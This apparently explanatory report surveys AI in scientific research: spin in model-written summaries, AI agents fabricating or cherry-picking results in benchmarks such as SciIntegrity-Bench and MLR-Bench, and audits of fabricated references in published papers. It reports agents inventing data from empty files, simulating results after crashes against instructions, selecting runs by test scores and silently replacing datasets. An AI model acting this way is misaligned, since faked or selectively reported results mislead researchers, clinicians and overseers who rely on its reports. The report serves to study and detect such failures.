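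Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, argue that the right amount of detail depends on the task. A very short summary is enough for deciding which papers to read, but writing a guideline requires much more detail. They express the value of a summary as R × U / C, where R is how much of the source a reader can recover, U is whether the reader can act on the text, and C is the effort of reading it. Shortening a summary reduces C, so its value rises at first. Below a certain length, the summary omits the conditions that make the claim valid, and U falls sharply. The formula is an illustration, and nobody has measured where this drop occurs.

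Some of the medical examples support the objection. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers in adults with obesity, and DeepSeek changed this to "is associated". The study counted this as an overgeneralisation, but the change would rarely mislead anyone.

Other changes are errors for almost any purpose. An abstract reported that among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor was associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk", which presents an association as a cause. In the breast cancer trial, the spin would have misled even a reader who only wanted to know whether the treatment had worked better.

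Spitale and Germani also consider the objection that many readers would otherwise read nothing. Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026), in *Trial Files*, say that more than 100 randomised trials appear every day. They created a newsletter that uses a language model to summarise selected trials for doctors. A rough summary may well be better than none, but adding the missing conditions often takes only a few words. "In a 26-week trial, weekly dulaglutide beat placebo on blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes but did not change BMI" is five words longer than LLaMA's version.

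## Invented results and unsupported conclusions in papers written by AI systems

In one of 231 test runs in *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026), a test of research integrity, Claude 4.6 Sonnet had to analyse sensor readings from industrial machines and write a report. The data file contained nine column headings and no data. Claude's output included a claim to have loaded 2,400 rows, a bearing temperature of 62.3°C, and a maintenance schedule for four machines that were not in the file. Checking references would not have exposed the false numbers, because they were presented as the report's own results.

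### From idea to finished paper

AI scientist systems divide research into steps and pass each step's output to the next. Suppose a hospital gives such a system the records of 5,000 patients and asks for a finding about velorin, the imaginary blood pressure drug.

| Step | What the system does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Proposes that velorin protects memory | The records contain no memory tests. |
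| Literature search | Looks for earlier work on the question | It cites a paper that does not exist. |
| Code | Writes a program to predict memory loss | The program crashes, and the system fills in made-up numbers. |
| Analysis | Tries 40 versions of the program | It reports only the version that happened to score best, or lets test data leak into training. |
| Write-up | Drafts the paper | It presents a weak association as a discovery, or copies a number from the wrong version. |
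| Self-review | Grades the draft | It approves a consistent draft without comparing it with the code. |

Test data are records held back until the end, to show how well a program works on cases it has not seen. If they leak into training, the program can partly memorise the answers.

Yang and colleagues report that in February 2026 a system called FARS wrote 100 papers in 228 hours, without human help, at a cost of about $1,040 each.

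### Failed runs and missing data

For *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 research tasks from machine learning workshops and tested Claude Code, a coding agent then running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on ten of them. In eight of the ten, the agent reported results that came from synthetic or placeholder data. According to the logs, this often began with a crash or a missing software package. Instead of reporting the failure, the agent wrote code to simulate results, even when its instructions forbade fabrication.

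Others often quote this as a fabrication rate of 80%, but with only ten tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%, and the model is old. The test is more useful for showing who can catch fabrication. Human reviewers, who worked mainly from the papers, noticed implausible values, such as a score of 0.65 where random guessing should give about 0.5. An automated judge that also read the code and logs found more cases.

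Yang and colleagues tested seven newer models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 33 tasks that could not be completed honestly, so the right response was to stop and explain why. Human annotators found explicit misconduct in 36 of the 231 runs (15.6%), ranging from one run for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 12 for Kimi 2.5 Pro. Including runs with flawed but less serious behaviour raises the figure to 34.2%. Because every task was designed to be impossible to complete honestly, neither figure estimates how often these models invent results in ordinary research.

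All seven models generated synthetic data when data were missing. Some of the reports disclosed this, which lets readers disregard the findings. Removing the pressure to finish from the prompt cut undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models generated synthetic data just as often.

Other failures involved wrong conclusions from real data. In one scenario, a shop set each month's advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales, so strong sales led to more advertising. Gemini considered a method for dealing with this in a code comment but used a simpler one in its analysis. Its report claimed a return on advertising of about 1,099%.

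*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a similar unsupported conclusion. Agents worked on the questions of two human-written papers, and the human authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no usable signal existed. Viet Nguyen, an author of the corresponding human paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

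### The best of many runs

A system can also mislead by reporting a real result selectively. Suppose it writes 20 programs, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on 1,000 cases. Chance moves each score up or down, typically by about 1.4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 72.7% on average. If the system reports only that program, it will claim an improvement that doesn't exist.

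Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose results in this way. They gave each system sets of five completed experiments, ranked from best to worst on both training data and validation data (a separate set for comparing versions). In half the trials the test scores followed the same ranking, and in the other half the researchers reversed them so that the worst experiment appeared to do best on the test. The table shows how often each system selected the best and worst experiments, as ranked by training and validation scores.

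| System | Best, normal scores | Best, reversed scores | Worst, normal scores | Worst, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

Test scores influenced which experiments both systems selected, and the influence was much stronger in The AI Scientist v2. This is partly a design fault, because the component that selects experiments has access to the test scores.

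Luo and colleagues also checked whether the systems trained on test data. They flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so that a program evaluated properly should score no more than about 80% or 70% on the test. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in another because it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller or synthetic set. Agent Laboratory changed the data in two of its 20 runs, and neither of the resulting papers disclosed the change.

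Newer agents still select favourable runs, according to the 2026 case study InnovationEval. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents in that study repeated nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this briefly or not at all. After the researcher removed the effect of the selection, little of the claimed improvement remained.

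Selection among runs is hard to detect from a paper because the paper leaves out the discarded runs. Luo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for four kinds of flaw, some of which they had planted. It was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, no better than guessing, and 74% of the time with the logs and code. Even then, it wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives later accuracy figures from the same team: 53.7% from the paper alone and 81.5% with the logs and code.

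### Nine newer agents

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding recent evaluation. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to published or recent papers in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. They also set out the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents attempted all 15, with internet access and no time limit.

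None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The table gives each model's results on that check, including the average share of integrity criteria its papers passed.

| Model | Papers passing, of 15 | Criteria passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% |
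| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% |

The check was strict, since one failed criterion was enough to fail a paper. Lee and colleagues call the 114 papers "not honest", but the faults varied greatly in seriousness. Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-examined the verdicts and found papers that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. About half of the checks on whether the paper matched the code failed, compared with 1% of the checks for numbers written directly into the code. Many of the same papers would probably pass the looser test in *ScientistOne* (2026), which counts a mismatch only if the paper describes a fundamentally different algorithm.

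Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced individual numbers back to the agents' files. Of the 256 numbers they labelled by hand, 53 were results without proper support. Only six of the 53 had no supporting entry in the files. The other 47 were real values attached to the wrong thing. One paper, for example, gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of quantum operations, but in the files 1.57 was the number of seconds a step took. After adjustment for how they chose the sample, about 81% of unsupported numbers were real values attached to the wrong thing.

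A number can appear in an experiment's files without supporting the paper's claim, just as a real reference can fail to support the sentence that cites it. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files accepts 87% to 95% of unsupported numbers. To catch them, a checker has to find out which run produced each number and what that number measures.

GPT-6-Astra judged the benchmark and also came first in it. A second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, graded 30 of the papers and ranked the groups of developers in the same order, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. But Claude Opus 5.5 passed twice as many papers as GPT-6-Astra did, so the pass rates are much less certain than the order.

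### Results that held up

The case for these systems rests on findings that people later confirmed. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Edison Scientific that spends up to 12 hours alternating between data analysis and literature search. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code. Scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports by repeating the analysis or searching the literature, without seeing the system's own code or sources. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

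| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was therefore least reliable at saying what its results meant, which is usually what readers most want to know. The company chose the three reports, and 19 interpretations are too few to estimate a precise rate. But the evaluation is unusually informative because it assesses each type of statement separately.

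In one project, Kosmos analysed brain chemistry in mice whose lowered body temperature had protected them from brain injury. Human researchers had already studied the same data but not yet published their work. Kosmos reached the same main conclusion, that cooling changed how the brain recycles the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and its estimates for the 15 leading substances were almost identical to theirs. This agreement is good evidence that the analysis was sound, but weaker evidence about the biology, because nobody measured new mice. Kosmos also ruled out a second explanation, which the human researchers had not done, although the data could not settle whether that explanation was correct.

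Other systems have led to possible treatments. *What doctors need to know about AI's rising role in medical research* (Marshall, 2026) describes the Virtual Biotech, a group of up to 37,000 agents that reviewed clinical trials and identified a promising treatment for lung cancer. The work appeared in *Science* in September 2026 and may have saved thousands of hours. Robin, an earlier system, proposes drug candidates that human researchers then test in the laboratory. This is slower than full automation, but the testing makes an invented result much less likely to go undetected.

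Acceptance by reviewers is weaker evidence. A paper by the AI system Zochi ranked in the top 8.2% of submissions to a leading language conference in 2025, but Luo and colleagues note that people checked Zochi's work at three stages. Automated reviewers are easier to fool, and *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment in which they accepted up to 82% of deliberately fabricated papers.

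Mathematics has a stronger safeguard. Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify several AI-written proofs from 2026 step by step. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they don't have to trust the system that wrote the proof. No program can check a biomedical conclusion in this way. Software can rerun an analysis and confirm its result, but the result alone doesn't show whether the patients were typical, the measurements were accurate or the drug caused the effect. Answering those questions usually requires new data.

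### Formulaic papers from open health data

A person with a chatbot can also produce weak papers quickly, without a fully automated system. A popular data source for these papers is the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests of people across the United States. Anyone can download the data. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* describes how a group could arrange hundreds of NHANES variables in a grid and search for statistically significant pairs without a hypothesis.

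In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) examined papers that link a single factor to a single disease. Such a paper might relate one vitamin to depression, although diet, income and illness affect both. *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* summarises the concerns from a review of 341 NHANES studies. Many of these studies used one factor where the disease called for several, did not correct for testing many associations, or did not explain why they used only part of the data.

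Different teams also publish the same analysis. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identifies 411 papers, in 112 journals, that examine the same factor and outcome as at least one other NHANES paper. Three of these factor-outcome pairings appeared in six papers each.

| Year | All NHANES papers | Redundant papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,944 | 3 | 0.2% |
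| 2022 | 2,535 | 12 | 0.5% |
| 2024 | 5,182 | 198 | 3.8% |

A redundant paper may still be correct, and an independent repeat can be valuable. But two teams that run the same test on the same survey data have not confirmed that the result holds for people outside the survey.

The problem probably extends beyond NHANES. For 36 large health datasets, Spick and colleagues used the trend before 2023 to forecast the number of papers, then compared the forecast with the actual number. According to the GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026), their results suggest that the surge in formulaic papers may be systematic, AI-assisted and accelerating.

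*AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊* (康語柔, 2026) summarises a September 2026 MedPage Today report on whether AI was flooding medical journals with "meaningless" research. Researchers had found that ChatGPT and Claude could easily produce papers of little substance, especially systematic reviews. The publisher Frontiers had rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts in the previous year because they were simple queries of public data, including over 3,000 based on NHANES. Elisabeth Bik, a scientific integrity consultant, said it was no longer possible to tell real research from fake. False references once exposed some AI-generated papers, but newer papers can look faultless.

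It is uncertain how much of the growth is due to AI. The timing fits, since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, but paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts, also produce work from templates. 王 (2026), in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象*, reports an estimate that 58% of results sections in biomedical papers from December 2025 show signs of AI writing, but the method cannot distinguish a results section that a model invented from one whose grammar it corrected.

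### One hundred tests at the 5% level

A statistical test at the 5% level will give a significant result 5% of the time when no association exists. If someone tests 100 factors that have no connection with a disease, five will look significant on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A paper that reports one of these findings and leaves out the other 99 tests will look normal.

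Some of the associations may be real, which changes how much a reader can trust a significant result. The table assumes that each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real association.

| Real associations among 100 | Real ones found | False ones found | False share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| 50 | 40 | 2.5 | 6% |

The simplest correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so with 100 tests each result needs a p-value below 0.0005. A p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if none exists. This correction reduces the chance of any false finding to about 5%, but it misses many real associations. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.0005, the second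 with 0.001, and so on up to 0.05. Every result up to and including the last p-value below its threshold counts as a finding.

Neither correction works if the researcher hides the number of tests, and neither shows that a correlation is causal. People who take a vitamin may differ from others in income, diet and exercise, and a huge sample will make the resulting association look more certain.

Coding agents make it possible to run far more tests, often without a clear count. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) notes that agents sometimes avoid selective reporting on their own, but that this gives no statistical guarantee. It proposes rerunning the agent and its analysis on many random subsets of the data. If the agent reports an analysis mainly when the subset favours it, the reruns reveal the bias and allow a correction. A human researcher could not repeat the process in the same way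 because they would remember the earlier results.

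## How many false references have entered published papers

In May 2026, two research teams published very different counts of false references in the scientific literature. Maxim Topaz's team found 4,046 in about three years of biomedical papers. Zhenyue Zhao and colleagues, mostly at Cornell, estimated that authors added 146,932 in 2025 alone, across four large collections of papers. Both teams examined PubMed Central, a free archive of full biomedical papers run by the US National Library of Medicine. Zhao's team estimated 8,140 false references there for August 2025, about twice as many as Topaz's team found in all three years.

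Topaz's team identified individual references to works that do not exist, whereas Zhao's team measured how much the share of unmatched references had risen since before ChatGPT, without determining which ones were false.

### The excess over the old error rate

An existence check always fails for some references to real works. Suppose it fails for 150 of every 10,000 references in papers from 2021 and 177 of every 10,000 in papers from 2025. If nothing else has changed, language models probably invented the extra 27. Nobody can tell which of the 177 were invented, but the rate of false references is about 0.27%.

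*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the paper by Zhao and colleagues, applies this method to 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, the earliest from January 2020. The matching had four steps:

1. Software extracted each title and searched for it in records from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed entries that were probably not academic references, which left 2.33% unmatched.
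3. The team extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. This left 1.54%.
4. The team looked up the rest in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if they found a clear record, or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

Two features of the method lower the estimate. The last step can count a false reference as real once enough papers have copied it, and checking only titles misses references that have a real title but the wrong authors or DOI.

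| Collection | Contents | References checked | Excess in August 2025 | Estimated false references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in mathematics, physics and computing | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

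The team checked a random 10% of PubMed Central papers. The August figure of 8,140 false references must be an estimate for the whole archive, scaled up from this sample, because at a rate of 0.27% it implies about 3 million references, while the sample averages fewer than 300,000 a month. This estimate makes up nearly two-thirds of the August total. The data end in August, so the figure of 146,932 for the year also assumes that the trend continued through December.

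The false references are spread across many papers, usually with only a few in each. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. On SSRN, the share with at least half unmatched rose more, by 2 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors accept a mixture of real and invented references from a chatbot and check few of them.

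### Who cites false references, and who gets the credit

To find out who the authors were, the team had to allow for not knowing which unmatched references were false. They gave each unmatched reference a probability p of being a language model's invention and a probability q of being an ordinary failure to match, with p + q = 1. In the example above, p would be 27/177, or 15%, for a reference from 2025. They then fitted the equation

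y = α + γ + δ + βp + θq + ε

where y is a characteristic such as the author's number of earlier papers, γ and δ adjust for the field and the month, and ε is the remaining error. The coefficient β estimates how papers with invented references differ from similar papers without them.

Last authors on papers with invented references had published less by 2022 than those in the comparison group: 62% fewer papers on arXiv, 63% fewer on bioRxiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. By 2025 this gap had closed, which Zhao and colleagues connect with evidence that language models help inexperienced researchers write more. But researchers who had published little by 2022 were often at the start of their careers, when output normally grows, so language models may explain only part of the change. Single authors and small teams also had higher rates of invented references.

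The team used arXiv to study which researchers the invented references credited. Names in the invented references were 22% less likely than names in real ones to match an existing researcher. The researchers they did match had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those in comparable real references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names. The real references in the same papers also tended to credit prominent authors. If a language model suggested those too, its bias towards well-known names affects far more citations than the false ones.

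### How many get past moderators and reviewers

arXiv has moderators, who use screening software but do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025 the rate of false references in rejected manuscripts was 2.2%, several times the rate in accepted ones. Accepted manuscripts are much more numerous, however, and the team estimates that 78.8% of all the non-existent references submitted to arXiv still appeared on the site.

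To test whether journals catch false references, the team took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and checked their published versions in PubMed Central. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the false references. This measures how often editors, reviewers or authors removed a false reference before publication. It doesn't cover preprints that journals rejected, which have no published version to compare.

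The rate of false references differed by journal impact mainly at the extremes. It was markedly higher in the tenth of journals with the lowest impact and markedly lower in the top tenth. Among the journals in between, it varied from 0.11% to 0.24% without a clear trend.

### Finding individual fabrications

Topaz's team published its results as a letter in *The Lancet*. The study covered 2,471,758 open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. These papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had a DOI or PMID that the team could check.

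According to CIDRAP, software retrieved the record for each identifier and compared it with the details in the reference. A series of filters, which relied partly on a language model, then set aside harmless differences such as shortened titles. The team searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classed a reference as fabricated if no database had its title. Otherwise, the reference was to a real work but had the wrong identifier.

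This method would have caught ChatGPT's false homocysteine reference, but only because that reference included a PMID.

Human reviewers checked 500 records and put the system's precision at 91%, so about 9% of the references it called fabricated were not fabricated. At that rate, roughly 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged could be mistakes. According to Practical Neurology, the team did not estimate recall, the share of all fabrications that the system finds.

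| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (end of the year) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The first figure, 1 in 458, is an average for all of 2025. The last column shows that most of the increase to 1 in 277 had happened by the end of that year, and that the rate then rose by only 11%.

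The 4,046 fabricated references were in 2,810 papers, and 91% of these papers had only one or two. The worst case was a 2025 paper about ways of joining the ureters to a piece of bowel, a step in some operations to divert urine, published in an open-access cancer journal. Eighteen of its 30 checked references were fabricated. All 18 fit this narrow subject, named real urologists and were dated 2023 or 2024.

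Reviews were 57% more likely than other papers to contain false references (16.7 per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6). Their longer reference lists may account for much of this difference. If a typical review has twice as many references as other papers, its rate per reference would be lower.

Topaz told Retraction Watch that the fabrications were concentrated in large open-access journals and publishers. One unnamed publisher had a rate of fabricated references more than fourteen times that of the most selective journals. The team examined only open-access papers, so these findings don't show how open-access journals compare with subscription journals.

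### Why the totals differ so much

The gap is partly due to the different periods covered. Topaz's total includes 2023, when fabrications were rare. At the rate for the end of 2025, with about 66,000 papers a month, his method would find roughly 340 fabricated references a month, which is still only about 4% of the 8,140 that Zhao's team estimated for August.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
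|---|---|---|
| What they counted | The rise in unmatched titles | Individual references judged fabricated |
| PubMed Central papers | 374,807, a 10% sample from 2020 to 2025 | 2,471,758 from 2023 to early 2026 |
| References without a usable identifier | Included | Excluded (23% of the total) |
| Real works missing from databases | Subtracted, if their share has not changed | Removed by filters and title searches, with about 9% of errors left |
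| Extrapolation | From the sample to the whole archive, and from August to December for the yearly total | None |
| Monthly number, late 2025 | 8,140 | About 340 |

The excluded references are probably the main reason. Seifi and Seyfi found that language models often leave out the identifier when they invent a reference. An invented DOI may also not resolve. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article added that few journals ask authors for PMIDs, so the publisher or PubMed Central probably adds most of them afterwards, using software that matches each reference to a record. If so, the software should find no match for a fabricated reference and add no PMID. Topaz's method would then catch mainly the fabrications that the software had linked to the wrong paper.

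Nobody has tested that explanation, but it is consistent with the numbers. If all the fabrications that Topaz's team missed were among the references without identifiers, about one in 90 of those references would have to be false. The same reader reported finding more than 300 suspicious articles just by searching for reference lists that credited a J. Doe and a J. Smith with the same work.

Zhao's estimate could also be too high, because it depends on the share of real but unmatched references staying the same after 2022. That share could have risen if authors began to cite more reports and other works that databases cover poorly, or if the databases did not yet include the newest papers. Some unmatched references may also be to real works whose titles chatbots reworded, which would make them corrupted rather than fabricated. If such causes raised the unmatched share by just 0.1 percentage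 points, they would account for more than a third of the estimate for PubMed Central. They would have to explain about 96% of the excess to bring the estimate down to the level of Topaz's count, which seems unlikely because the excess is larger in papers and fields with more signs of AI writing. The true number is probably much closer to Zhao's.

In a third estimate, *Nature* journalists Naddaf and Quill reported in April 2026 that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid AI-generated references, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). At Topaz's rate for 2025, there would have to be more than nine million publications in a year for even 20,000 to be affected, and most counts of the world's annual output are lower than that. *Nature*'s estimate therefore also suggests that Topaz's method misses many cases.

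### Criticisms, and causes other than chatbots

Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, called Topaz's findings serious. But she told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too little detail about its methods. Because an AI system did much of the work, she said, confidence in the results depends on how the team designed and tested that system and whether others could repeat the audit. The low estimate of errors among the flagged references addresses part of her concern, though it was based on only 500 records.

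Mohammad Hosseini, the Northwestern researcher, called the analysis "simplistic". Topaz's team counted all false references equally, although one in an introduction may do little harm, while one that supplies a number for a calculation can undermine the paper. Hosseini also thinks that real but inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are a bigger problem, and that nobody can yet detect them well. These objections don't make the count wrong, but they limit what we can infer from it about damage to science.

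Neither team can prove that a language model wrote any particular reference. Topaz's team names three possible sources: careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills. These can overlap, since a paper mill can use a chatbot. The team found one pattern that suggested a paper mill. In 2025, the same two people co-authored 11 papers in one surgical journal, on subjects as varied as gene-editing diagnostics, vaccines and gut bacteria. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total. Changes in which journals PubMed Central covers could also have affected the trend.

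The timing of the rise in false references suggests that language models contributed, but publication delays may not fully explain it. According to 林, Topaz attributes the sharp rise in mid-2024 to chatbots becoming popular in 2023 and biomedical papers taking 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. Yet Zhao's team also dates the steepest rise to mid-2024, mainly in preprints, which do not have that delay. They suggest that tools that search the web and assemble references automatically may have contributed. Among the research areas on arXiv, those with more AI-assisted writing tended to have more false references, but the correlation of 0.44 leaves much of the difference between areas unexplained.

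Topaz's group acknowledges in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) that an audit of published papers cannot show which models produced the fabricated references. The group also cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers from the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. If that estimate is right, the great majority of papers written with AI contain no fabricated reference that the audit could detect.

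### Audits of computing conferences

Computer scientists have examined their own conferences more closely, often checking every suspicious reference by hand. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) studied 17,842 papers from three major conferences on language processing. Software flagged 2,950 papers containing references that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv but had no close match by title. After manual checks, Sakai and colleagues judged that 295 papers contained a hallucinated reference, 20 of them from 2024 and 275 from 2025. Their definition includes some badly corrupted references to real works. At EMNLP 2025, the last conference studied, 3.7% of papers were affected.

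*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) compared papers from four high-performance computing conferences in 2021 and 2025. It found no false references in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers. Some of the 38 were to real works with rephrased titles. All four conferences required authors to declare their use of AI, but none of the papers declared using it for citations. One cited title appeared only on the networking site ResearchGate, in an unfinished document with empty figures that was uploaded on the day of the conference's submission deadline.

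*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 100 fabricated references from 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Ansari judged 66 to be complete inventions and 27 to be mixtures of real and false details. Two were unfinished templates, one of which credited "Firstname Lastname". The data came from GPTZero, which sells a tool for finding such references, and Ansari classified the references alone. He reports that every reference combined at least two kinds of deception, but his method guaranteed this result by assigning each one both a primary and a secondary category.

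The largest of these audits, *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), covers 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences. Software flagged 2,530 of their 2.2 million references, and 16 people spent about a month checking the flagged ones. More than half were real academic works, and another fifth were websites and similar sources. The remaining 739 were invalid. The team could not trace 603 of these, and the other 136 had serious errors in their details.

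| Audit | Conferences | Papers affected before 2025 | Papers affected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | Three in language processing | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% |
| Bienz and colleagues | Four in high-performance computing | 0% (2021) | 3.7% |
| Ansari | NeurIPS | not examined | 1.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight in AI and security | 0.89% (2020–2024) | 1.61% |

The last row shows why a baseline matters, because invalid references were already present at a similar rate in 2020, well before ChatGPT. For example, a 2022 security paper cited a conference paper called "Heimdallr" that does not appear in the conference's proceedings. If the old causes continued at the same rate, they would account for more than half of the affected papers in 2025. Some errors come from trusted websites. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for AugMix, a well-known method, and Xu and colleagues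 traced the mistake to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers.

An audit can also overcount false references. In January 2026 Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a reader queried the figure, he checked the papers again and found that none of the 939 citations he had called phantoms was fabricated. He withdrew the figure in November, in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026). His software had extracted the references from PDF files, losing spaces so that DOIs ran into the words after them, and had counted fragments of tables as references.

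For the second audit, İlter read the references from the authors' source files and found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%. Eleven of the 13 were in two papers, so a different choice of 50 papers could easily have given a rate several times higher or lower. Nine of the fabrications were in papers where the first audit had failed to read any citations. Automated counts that nobody has checked by hand could miss fabrications in the same way. Zhao's team avoided much of this problem by using structured data for three of its collections and source files for most arXiv papers.

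### What authors and reviewers say they check

Xu and colleagues also surveyed 94 researchers. Of the 86 who answered a question about AI, 75 said they used it in their research. The table gives some of the other answers.

| Statement | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copy formatted references without checking them | 94 researchers | 41.5% |
| Cite papers that AI suggested without reading them | 75 AI users | 17.3% |
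| Do not check references thoroughly when reviewing | 30 reviewers | 76.7% |
| Have never suspected a fake reference when reviewing | 30 reviewers | 80.0% |

The respondents chose to answer a survey about citations, so they may be more careful than most. Some probably also overstated their care, since 86.7% said they verify references, which is hard to reconcile with the first row. The reviewers' answers fit Zhao's finding that most false references in preprints remain in the published version, since reviewers who never suspect a reference have no reason to look it up.

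### Whether the numbers have begun to fall

Newer models fabricate fewer references, so the number in new papers should eventually fall. Bienz and colleagues expect complete fabrications to disappear because they could not get ChatGPT-5 to produce one, although it still gave wrong authors and DOIs. In other tests, models of that generation did fabricate references.

Published papers do not yet show a fall in false references. The highest rate Topaz found is also the most recent, from early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that hallucinated references at SIGCSE TS, a major computing education conference, rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026, a language-processing conference, found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks. Sakai's team had found 32 such papers in the main programme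 and its companion volume a year earlier. Part of that increase may reflect a more thorough search, since Sakai's team examined only some of the references.

All these papers are too old to show the effect of the newest models. If publication takes 100 to 200 days after submission, the biomedical papers from early 2026 that Topaz's team checked were submitted in the second half of 2025. Manuscripts submitted in September 2026 would mostly appear between December 2026 and April 2027. Authors who keep using older models, or who copy false references from other papers, would further delay the fall in false references.

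Any change in the rate should appear first in preprints, because they are posted within days. Zhao's preprint data end in August 2025, when the rate was still rising. A later fall could result from screening for false references, which publishers and preprint servers have begun to do. Comparing submitted manuscripts with published ones would help show whether authors were submitting fewer false references or editors were catching more.

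## How false claims spread to guidelines, policy and other models

Errors in a published paper can reach people who never read it. Reviews reuse its results, scholarly indexes copy its reference list, officials cite it in reports, and chatbots retrieve it as evidence. Researchers have traced some of these routes in detail, but others are still inferences.

### From trials to clinical guidelines

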